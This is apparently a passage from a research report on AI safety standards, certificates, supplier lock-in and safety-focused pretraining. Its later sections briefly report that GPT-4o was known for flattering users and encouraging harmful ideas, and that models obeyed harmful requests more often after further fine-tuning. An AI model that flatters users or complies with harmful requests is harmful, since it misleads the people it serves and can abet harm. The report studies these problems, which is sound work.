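A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, drafts the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. National standards bodies send experts to it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that just over half of the committee's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth represented civil society. The national bodies vote on the drafts, so companies cannot simply approve their own methods, but the experts who write the drafts decide which methods come to a vote.

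The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the final formal vote if they had already passed an earlier one. A draft standard for providers' quality management systems went out for public comment the same month. It covers how a provider organises and checks its work, so a company could probably change its training method and still comply. The drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity could be more restrictive if they require particular tests.

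Skipping a vote gets standards to providers sooner, but it gives outsiders one less chance to object that a draft excludes a good alternative. Correcting a mistake could be slow, because the committee would have to revise the standard, the national bodies would have to approve it, and the Commission would have to publish a new reference before the presumption applied to the revised text. Meanwhile, a provider could use a better method but would have to make its own case for compliance.

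### Certificates that customers ask for

Customers may refuse to buy from an organisation without a certificate, even if no law requires one. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which an international committee of experts from national standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's management system, such as having an AI policy and assessing the risks of its products. The organisation chooses from a list of controls and must justify leaving any out. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years.

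A customer can therefore learn little from the certificate about how a particular model behaves. A company could follow all its procedures and still train a dangerous model. It could also switch to a safer training method and keep the certificate.

The British Standards Institution also assesses particular products. One of its new schemes is based on NIST's risk management framework and ISO guidance, and another tests applications built on language models. Biometric Update reports that the tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. Because these are outcomes, developers can use any method to improve them. But a customer who chose products only by these scores would give developers no reason to reduce other dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

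In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a more specialised certificate for AI agents with more than 50 controls against problems such as unauthorised actions. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the requirements, does the technical testing, issues the certificate and accredits the auditors. It also sells insurance that companies can buy once certified. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use.

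AIUC has a reason to be lenient, since each certificate can bring in an insurance customer. Its founders reply that it also has a reason to be strict, because it would have to pay if a certified agent caused losses. That is a fair reply for losses the insurance covers, but it does not address harm to people who cannot make a claim, or a disaster that costs far more than the policy pays.

AIUC also has unusual power over new safety methods. If its testers did not recognise a new safeguard, a company using it might lose both its certificate and its insurance. No independent accreditation body oversees AIUC's decisions. But AIUC tests certified agents every quarter and controls its own rules, so it could accept a better safeguard much faster than an international committee could. For now, a company can ignore AIUC-1 unless its customers insist on it.

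### What the American developers have promised

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must explain how they take account of national and international standards and of best practices that the industry agrees on. Each developer writes its own framework, and the law does not set rules for how to train a model. A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change and give reasons.

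In September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no penalties. The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and that there is no common auditor or required testing method.

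According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since committed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist, and would have to rely on each company's own account of what its controls should do.

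The accord leaves developers free to use a safer method, but it could limit that freedom later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the text allows for the measures to eventually become law. If Congress required all developers to follow the companies' agreed practices, a newcomer with a different approach would have to change that approach or persuade Congress to amend the law.

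Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but as of late September nobody had explained how it would enforce those standards.

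The three companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike the new body, FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it and approves most of its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without official authority, the new body would probably be open to the same kind of lawsuit as the steel companies. That risk gives its founders a reason to treat competitors' methods fairly.

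The founders could exclude others without intending to, by making current practice compulsory. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test models for dangerous capabilities. The document calls this description a snapshot because the science is advancing rapidly. If the authority made this snapshot a requirement, developers might have to keep running outdated tests alongside better ones.

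The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and contributes to international standards, as described in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It has limited power to exclude a method because developers can withhold their models. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to work on compatible AI security standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This could save developers from having to prove the same thing twice, but it would also spread any mistake in the standards to both countries.

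The main schemes leave developers with different amounts of freedom.

| Scheme | Who writes the rules | What they specify | Who can revise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Experts in a European committee | Management processes and, potentially, tests | The committee, national bodies and the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | Risk management steps, with room for alternatives | The Commission can organise a revision |
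| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | How an organisation manages AI | The committee, with a review at least every five years |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Controls and tests for AI agents | AIUC |
| California's 2025 law | The legislature; each developer writes its framework | What the framework must discuss | The legislature for the law; the developer for its framework |
| White House Accord | The signatories | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | The signatories |
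| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its founders' proposed body | Testing, incident reports and auditors | Not announced |

### Should the industry set its own standards?

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) argues that a well-designed private standards body would work better than legislation alone, because legislatures have to satisfy too many interest groups and cannot keep up with changes in AI. About 600 private bodies already set standards in the United States. Their members can agree not to use an unsafe product, and insurers can refuse to cover it.

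Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, does not think competitors should simply agree to slow AI development, because they would choose the pace that made them the most money. Courts are much more willing to accept genuine product standards. In a case about commercial refrigerators, a court held that a company whose design had failed must show discrimination or clearly unreasonable conduct. That rule protects honest standards bodies from constant lawsuits, but a developer with a better method could lose in court if the standards body had merely been too cautious.

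Hovenkamp writes that the steel companies had plastic conduit voted down regardless of its merit. The jury was less harsh, finding that Allied partly believed its own safety argument, and this makes the case more relevant to AI. Engineers who have spent years on one training method may sincerely think it is the safest, and their employers may profit from that belief. A rule against bad faith would not remove this bias. The standards body would need to limit the votes of companies with a stake in the result and publish its reasons for rejecting an alternative.

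Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others judge their systems. The American arrangements support this, since California lets each developer write its own safety framework and the signatories of the accord will develop their standards together. Europe fits less well because independent experts wrote the code of practice, although companies are well represented on the committee for high-risk AI.

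Whether developers write separate standards or a shared one affects the adoption of safer methods. A company that controls its own standard can change it as soon as it finds a better method, so it has little risk of lock-in but may also face little pressure to improve. A shared standard can force careless companies to do more, but changing it requires agreement from competitors who may prefer the old method.

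### Competing private verifiers

Another proposal would separate the people who write the requirements from those who check them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put forward a version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar one. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private organisations to verify them. AI developers would choose among these verifiers. In Fathom's version, developers who joined would get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

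This arrangement could help new safety methods. A government agency may lack the expertise to judge them, while private verifiers would have a commercial reason to develop better and cheaper tests. If one verifier insisted on an old method, a developer could go to another. Radiant had no alternative, because the gas companies accepted only one association's seal.

The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let developers certified by a state-approved private body use the certificate as a defence when sued for injury or property damage. That defence makes certification more valuable, so a developer wrongly refused it loses more. The 2025 text of AB 1405, a more modest California bill, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It did not specify which safety methods auditors should accept.

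Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would compete to be lenient. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies that judged packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency would not give a package the top grade, a bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but a strict agency lost business immediately. Any penalty for bad ratings would come years later and be too small to threaten an agency's survival.

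Supporters of licensed verifiers can answer that a government could withdraw a licence sooner. Scholl doubts that governments would be strict enough. He notes that an accountant for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If three verifiers served the whole AI industry, a government might be equally reluctant to close one.

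Customers may not correct the problem either. Scholl observes that someone who buys a building usually wants strict fire rules, because their own building might burn. A company that buys an AI system may care more about its features than its safety if most of the harm would fall on other people.

The freedom to change verifiers can therefore help both good methods that one verifier has wrongly rejected and bad methods that one has rightly rejected. To see how much, suppose that each verifier rejects 30 percent of sound new methods and approves 10 percent of unsafe ones, and that different verifiers make their mistakes independently.

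| Rule | Sound methods approved | Unsafe methods approved |
|---|---|---|
| The government assigns one verifier | 70% | 10% |
| The developer may try three and needs one approval | 97% | 27% |
| The government assigns three and two must approve | 78% | 3% |

Letting developers shop around for a verifier almost eliminates wrongful rejections but nearly triples the share of unsafe methods that pass. A panel of three verifiers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single verifier, but costs three times as much. This advantage disappears if the verifiers all use the same tests and so make the same mistakes.

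Scholl mentions random assignment as a remedy for rating agencies but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve verification. The objection seems right if verifiers get the same amount of work however well they perform. A government could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose past judgements had proved correct. But it would need a reliable record of which approved systems later caused harm, and for rare disasters that record would come too late.

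Scholl's argument is stronger than the case for free choice of verifier, at least for dangers that affect people outside the transaction. Credit-rating agencies had many of the same incentives, with disastrous results. But his argument does not show that a single official assessor would be better for new safety methods. If that assessor made a mistake, developers would have no other assessor to go to.

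### Whether any AI standard blocks a safer method

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer giving up a safer training method because of a standard or certificate. The EU's harmonised standards could lead to one after December 2027, when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect. The effect would probably be greatest for biometric systems, because a provider that departed from the standards would need an outside assessment. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models are already asked to justify using means other than those in the code of practice, but the code is explicitly open to better alternatives, so it is less likely to exclude safer methods.

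The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become a larger obstacle if its founders launch it as planned. Its standards would be voluntary at first, as the gas association's seal was, but a developer might have to use the authority's preferred methods to stay in business if cloud companies, insurers or government buyers refused to deal with developers that its auditors had not approved. The authority could reduce this risk by accepting any method that achieved the required result, and by letting someone other than the founders' employees judge whether a method had achieved it.

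## Dependence on suppliers of models, chips and tools

Even if no standard or certificate restricts a firm, it may be unable to use a safer method, because it can use only what its suppliers sell. Most AI products come from a chain of companies. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells processors to a model developer, or to a cloud company that rents them out. The developer sells access to its model to another firm, which builds a product on it for users. Airport fuel sellers are a similar middle link, since pilots can burn only the fuel those sellers stock.

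| Link | Can choose | Has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which calculations its chips do quickly | What large customers will pay for |
| Model developer | Training data, training methods, safeguards, when to withdraw a model | The chips on sale and the software that runs them |
| Firm that builds on a model | Supplier, instructions to the model, extra filters, which actions need a person's approval | How the developer pretrained the model |
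| User | Which product to use, unless an employer decides | Almost everything else |

The developer has by far the most choice. Very few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model, so their pretraining decisions affect everyone further down the supply chain.

### Chips and the hardware lottery

A developer's own choices depend partly on what chips do well. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

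Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of simple multiplications involved. In the 2000s researchers began running neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which chip makers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

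Chip makers have since optimised their products for neural networks, which can put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Most of them use the transformer design, and chips tuned to it may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

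According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to design. Developing one makes commercial sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Designers therefore build for methods that already have many users, and the resulting chips attract more users to those methods, which is a form of increasing returns.

But researchers can also influence the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which helps create a market for them. Hooker expected chip makers to correct some of the biases she described, and noted that the first chips to support sparse networks, in which many of the connection weights are zero, were already on sale.

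None of Hooker's examples is a safety method. The safety methods developers use most, such as filtering data, human feedback and adversarial training, need the same kinds of calculation as ordinary training, so current chips suit them well. Sparse networks are a more plausible example of a safety method held back by chips. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that language models with very few connections were easier to interpret, but cost far more to train than ordinary models of similar ability. Current chips are probably part of the reason, because they are poor at skipping the zeros scattered through such models. However, the researchers worked only with small models, and it is unclear how much of the extra cost better chips would remove. Hooker points out that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

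### CUDA

Software can have the same effect. Hooker writes that until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules, and that people working on neural networks mostly had to make do with lower-level languages. Nvidia's CUDA platform has a similar position today. Programmers have been writing and tuning code for it since 2007.

A developer that switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retune its fastest routines, then check that training still gives the same results. Its engineers also have to learn new tools. Each additional user of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes the platform slightly more attractive to the next one, because there is more code to borrow and more people to hire.

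The largest developers can afford to use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Widely used programming frameworks such as PyTorch also hide many of the differences between chips. A university group that relies on borrowed CUDA code has much less freedom to switch.

Dependence on CUDA does not tie a developer to an unsafe way of training, because a company that uses only Nvidia's chips can still change its training data or feedback methods. This dependence matters for safety mainly if a safer method needs operations that Nvidia's chips and software handle badly, and then only to the extent that the developer cannot afford an alternative.

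### What switching models involves

A firm that buys access to a model cannot change its pretraining. If the supplier trained the model on text about making weapons, the firm can block dangerous answers but cannot remove the knowledge. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples. Others publish the weights, so customers can retrain the model more thoroughly, but they still start from the supplier's pretraining.

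A buyer that wants a model with safer pretraining therefore has to switch to one. This can involve several kinds of work:

- **Prompts.** These are the written instructions that tell a model how to do its job. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which follows one company's search product through successive OpenAI models, found that prompts written for one model can work less well on the next.
- **Tests.** The firm has to check the new model on its own tasks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) calls manual checking prohibitively expensive when a company has many products, and notes that a new model may do badly only because the prompt was written for the old one.
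- **Integrations.** The new model may use different settings, or connect differently to databases and other tools.
- **Security approvals.** A bank, hospital or army may have to clear a new supplier before giving it any data.

The best available measurements of customers' dependence on model suppliers come from model retirements. Suppliers regularly switch off old models, and their customers' software stops working unless they replace the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that software projects made because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring a model. Of the 2,236 changes that named a replacement, only 8 percent moved to a different supplier, and another 16 percent added a second supplier and kept the first.

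The amount of new code depended on how deeply the project had built the model in.

| Type of project | Median lines of code added |
|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 63 |
| Has the model search stored documents | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 693 |

The last figure comes from only 62 projects, but it makes sense that it is high, because fine-tuning changes one particular model and the customer has to repeat it when that model is no longer available. A firm that has fine-tuned a model to behave more safely may therefore find it harder to switch than a firm that used the model unmodified.

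Most projects only sent prompts, and six lines of code is a small barrier. The switches were mostly to the same supplier's next model, and moving to a competitor would take longer. But many projects probably stayed because they had no strong reason to leave, so the 8 percent figure is weak evidence of lock-in. Better evidence would come from customers who wanted a competitor's model but gave up because switching took too much work.

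Counting lines of code also leaves out the work of testing. Kim found that only 4.5 percent of the changes mentioned a set of tests, so some of these moves may have taken little work because nobody checked the results. In one project, a feature meant to identify a dog's breed returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog after its model failed. Kim's sample is also limited to public code, much of it from small projects. Switching probably costs a bank with strict security rules much more.

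AI coding tools may make switching suppliers cheaper, since they can rewrite existing code to work with another supplier. In Kim's data, 43 percent of the changes credited an AI assistant as a co-author. But Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that firms whose software is written by AI come to depend on whoever controls the AI. Both effects could happen together, making it easier for firms to change the model inside their product but harder to give up the one that maintains it.

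Model customers also differ from pilots and typists in that they often cannot keep the old product. Kim estimates that 82 percent of the moves came after the supplier's shutdown date. About 13 percent were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing one of its services, compared with 89 percent after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days. A late move did not always mean that a project had broken, since some were not in active use. So a customer can depend heavily on its supplier without being stuck with an older model, because the supplier can force it to upgrade.

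### Europe's rule on modified models

A firm that has a model's weights might want to retrain it to make it safer. European law could discourage this by treating the firm as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission published guidelines on this question in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

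Sometimes the firm does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Ordinary safety training uses far less computation than even the lower threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples of safe behaviour therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a firm could do almost 800 times as much before reaching the threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for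 general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The rule could matter to a firm that wanted to repeat a large part of pretraining with safer data, because the threshold is based on the amount of computing used, whatever the purpose of the change. For most models the new duties would be modest. They cover only the modification and require documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy. But a firm that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model has to meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Some firms might stop just short of the threshold to avoid this. Few firms would face that choice, because that much computing would probably cost several million dollars.

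The original developer does not face this problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that a model always counts as the same model when its own developer trains it further. The rule therefore gives Google or Anthropic no reason to delay a safer round of training, and it is unlikely to deter many of their customers either.

### GPT-4o: an older model that users wanted back

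In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was less engaging, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back the same week, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026). Only paying subscribers could use it. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

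GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery. These users liked that quality, but it worried some experts because a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage a person's harmful ideas. Some users had come to think of it as a companion.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after restoring it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until April 3. Programmers could still use it after that, but OpenAI planned to shut down the oldest version on October 23. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some users were still campaigning to save the model in October, and that one had asked OpenAI to publish its weights.

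User attachment kept the older model, GPT-4o, in service for half a year, but this was mostly not lock-in. Subscribers could change models with a click, and other people's choices made little difference to them. They stayed because they liked GPT-4o better. A few had built routines around it, which created a small switching cost. The episode better illustrates that customers may like a product for the same reason that it is unsafe, a problem that no change to standards or certificates would solve.

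### The Pentagon's seven months without a quick replacement

The US Defense Department found it much harder to give up a model. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company whose models ran on the department's classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted that the contract rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

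On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would stop using Claude within six months. On March 5 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that an order the next day gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude and required contractors to stop using it in their work for the department. The department would consider exceptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative.

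The department missed Hegseth's deadline. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On October 5 the department told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

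Accounts of the last few weeks differ. Michael said everything on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved to other models months earlier. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September and that Claude was part of Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

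It is unclear how much of the seven months was technical work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and the military used Claude in that war. Commanders had good reason not to replace a tool they relied on mid-war, and a former official told the BBC there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other suppliers. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the department, thought Claude was difficult to remove because Maven's operator, Palantir, had integrated it so deeply. The department also had to arrange for other companies' models to run on networks where only Claude had been available.

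The dispute was about who decides what the military may use a model for, so it doesn't show which model is safer. It does suggest how long switching models can take once a large organisation has approved only one for secret work. An organisation that wanted to switch to a safer model might face a similar wait, whereas small GitHub projects made the same kind of change with a median of six lines of code.

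Anthropic's legal fight with the government is also about dependence on suppliers. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. Almost any company that sells access to its own model has this power over its customers. In August a California judge had ruled in Anthropic's favour on a separate designation. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

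Michael has said it was a mistake to rely on only one model, whoever made it. With several approved models, the military could drop one much faster. But it would have to test and approve each of them, and do so again whenever a supplier released a new version.

### When many firms use the same model

Relying on one model is a risk for a single customer, and a different kind of risk when many customers rely on the same one. Suppose ten firms each use a model with a 5 percent chance every year of a serious failure, such as an attacker getting around its safeguards. In the first column, the ten firms use different models that fail independently.

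| | Ten different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms affected per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one firm is affected | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected together | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The average damage is the same whether or not the firms share a model, and with a shared model most years pass without a failure. But when the shared model fails, no firm is left to take over the others' work. If the firms are hospitals or banks, all ten failing at once could do far more harm than ten failures spread over twenty years.

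Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse even when nothing has gone wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model in which two employers hire from the same group of applicants. Each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the employer who chooses second gets the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes in it. Using its own judgement, even if less accurate, that employer might have found a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low. In some cases each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if neither used it. The developers who could win business from each other by keeping an old method face the same type of problem.

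*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. All three will reject one good applicant in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they use the same system. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often than independent systems would have. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how the builders had adapted it. Ten firms that use one model in different ways will therefore usually fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

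The same concentration can also spread a safer practice quickly. In the earlier example of 100 users, a safer practice needed 30 adopters before anyone else would gain by joining them. If all 100 bought the practice from one supplier, the supplier could switch them all at once, and nobody would have to go first. AI developers already do something similar when they retire models. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, and judging by Kim's figures, most customers of a retired model move to the same supplier's next one. If Anthropic had trained the newer models with a safer method, those customers would have received it without choosing it, many without knowing.

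A supplier cannot do this with a model whose weights it has published, because users can keep running the old copy. An upgrade can also make a particular product less safe even if the new model is safer in general. A firm may have written its prompts and filters around the old model's weaknesses, and the new model will have different ones. Few of the projects in Kim's study mentioned any tests, so a firm that loses a safeguard this way may not find out until something goes wrong.

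## Safety during pretraining: a possible AI case

When a supplier moves its customers to a new model, they get whatever safety its developer trained into it. Developers do most of this safety work after pretraining, but since 2023 several research groups have reported that models can be safer if some of it happens during pretraining. This approach is the best-documented candidate for a safer way of training AI that developers may be slow to adopt because another method is already established.

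### How developers came to rely on post-training

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If a user types a question, it may add more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Learning from human feedback, which researchers had earlier used to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, offered a way to fix this. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

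1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

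The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text. The work involved about 40 contractors, and the main training run for the largest model needed only 1.6 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

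Developers therefore had a commercial reason to adopt the method, since it gave customers a more useful product for far less than the price of a larger model. Ouyang and colleagues also knew that developers might not adopt a method that damaged a model's abilities, so they mixed some pretraining text into the last step, which prevented most of the losses they had seen on standard tests. However, InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Its success shows that a training method can spread quickly when customers like the result, which is less encouraging for methods whose only benefit is safety.

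Post-training then became easier as more people used it. Developers cut costs by using AI models for much of the rating, and in 2023 researchers introduced a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, that needs no separate reward model. Others published collections of safety conversations. Three of the pretraining studies described below used two of these, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, to post-train their models. This is a modest example of increasing returns, since each team that shares its data or code makes post-training cheaper for the next.

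Testing practices also developed around post-training. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) describe a cycle in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, developers post-train the model to avoid them, and the testers try again. They argue that this routine made companies' safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators even though it cannot guarantee safety. Raters make mistakes, the reward model can generalize wrongly from their choices, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They are right that post-training cannot guarantee safety, but neither can pretraining methods, which researchers judge by the same kinds of test. A more specific weakness of post-training is that a small amount of further training can often undo it, even if a customer only wants the model to get better at mathematics.

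### Marking good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether a model would behave better if it received feedback throughout pretraining. Their models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The best of the five methods they compared, called conditional training, works like this:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, for example by how offensive it is.
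2. Software puts a "good" marker before each sentence with an acceptable score and a "bad" marker before each of the others.
3. The model learns to predict the text together with its markers.
4. When somebody uses the model, the software begins with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

The model can still learn facts and language from offensive text, but it learns to keep that text apart from the rest. The average toxicity of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did as well as an ordinary model on general language tests, though a version trained on computer code was worse at programming.

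In an experiment on leaks of personal information, models did better the earlier the markers were introduced. The model that had markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that got them only for the second half and 0.0023 for one that got them only for the last tenth. Developers at the time usually devoted even less of training to this kind of work, under 2 percent of the budget. But the classifier that marked the training text also graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. Korbak and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI had used, because their own attempts at it gave poor results, and a skilled post-training team might have narrowed the gap.

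### Rewriting harmful text

Two years later, Maini, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a larger model, SafeLM, with 1.7 billion parameters (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025). They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, then rewrote many of the harmful ones. They turned moderately harmful documents into educational material. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what had happened. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

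The researchers then post-trained the models for safety and afterwards trained them briefly on school mathematics, as a customer might. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
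| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

Removing everything harmful from the training data made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful material and so could not learn how to respond to it.

Before the mathematics training, harmful requests almost never succeeded with any of the models. Someone testing the finished models then would have found no reason to prefer the expensive pretraining. The difference appeared only after the additional training, so it matters a great deal if customers can retrain a model and much less if they can only send it prompts.

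Studies disagree about how much ability SafeLM lost. Maini and colleagues found that it did about as well on standard tests as a model they had trained on ordinary web text. But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeLM averaged 27 percent on four tests, against 48 percent for SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM scored 26.6 percent on one of them, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give 25 percent.

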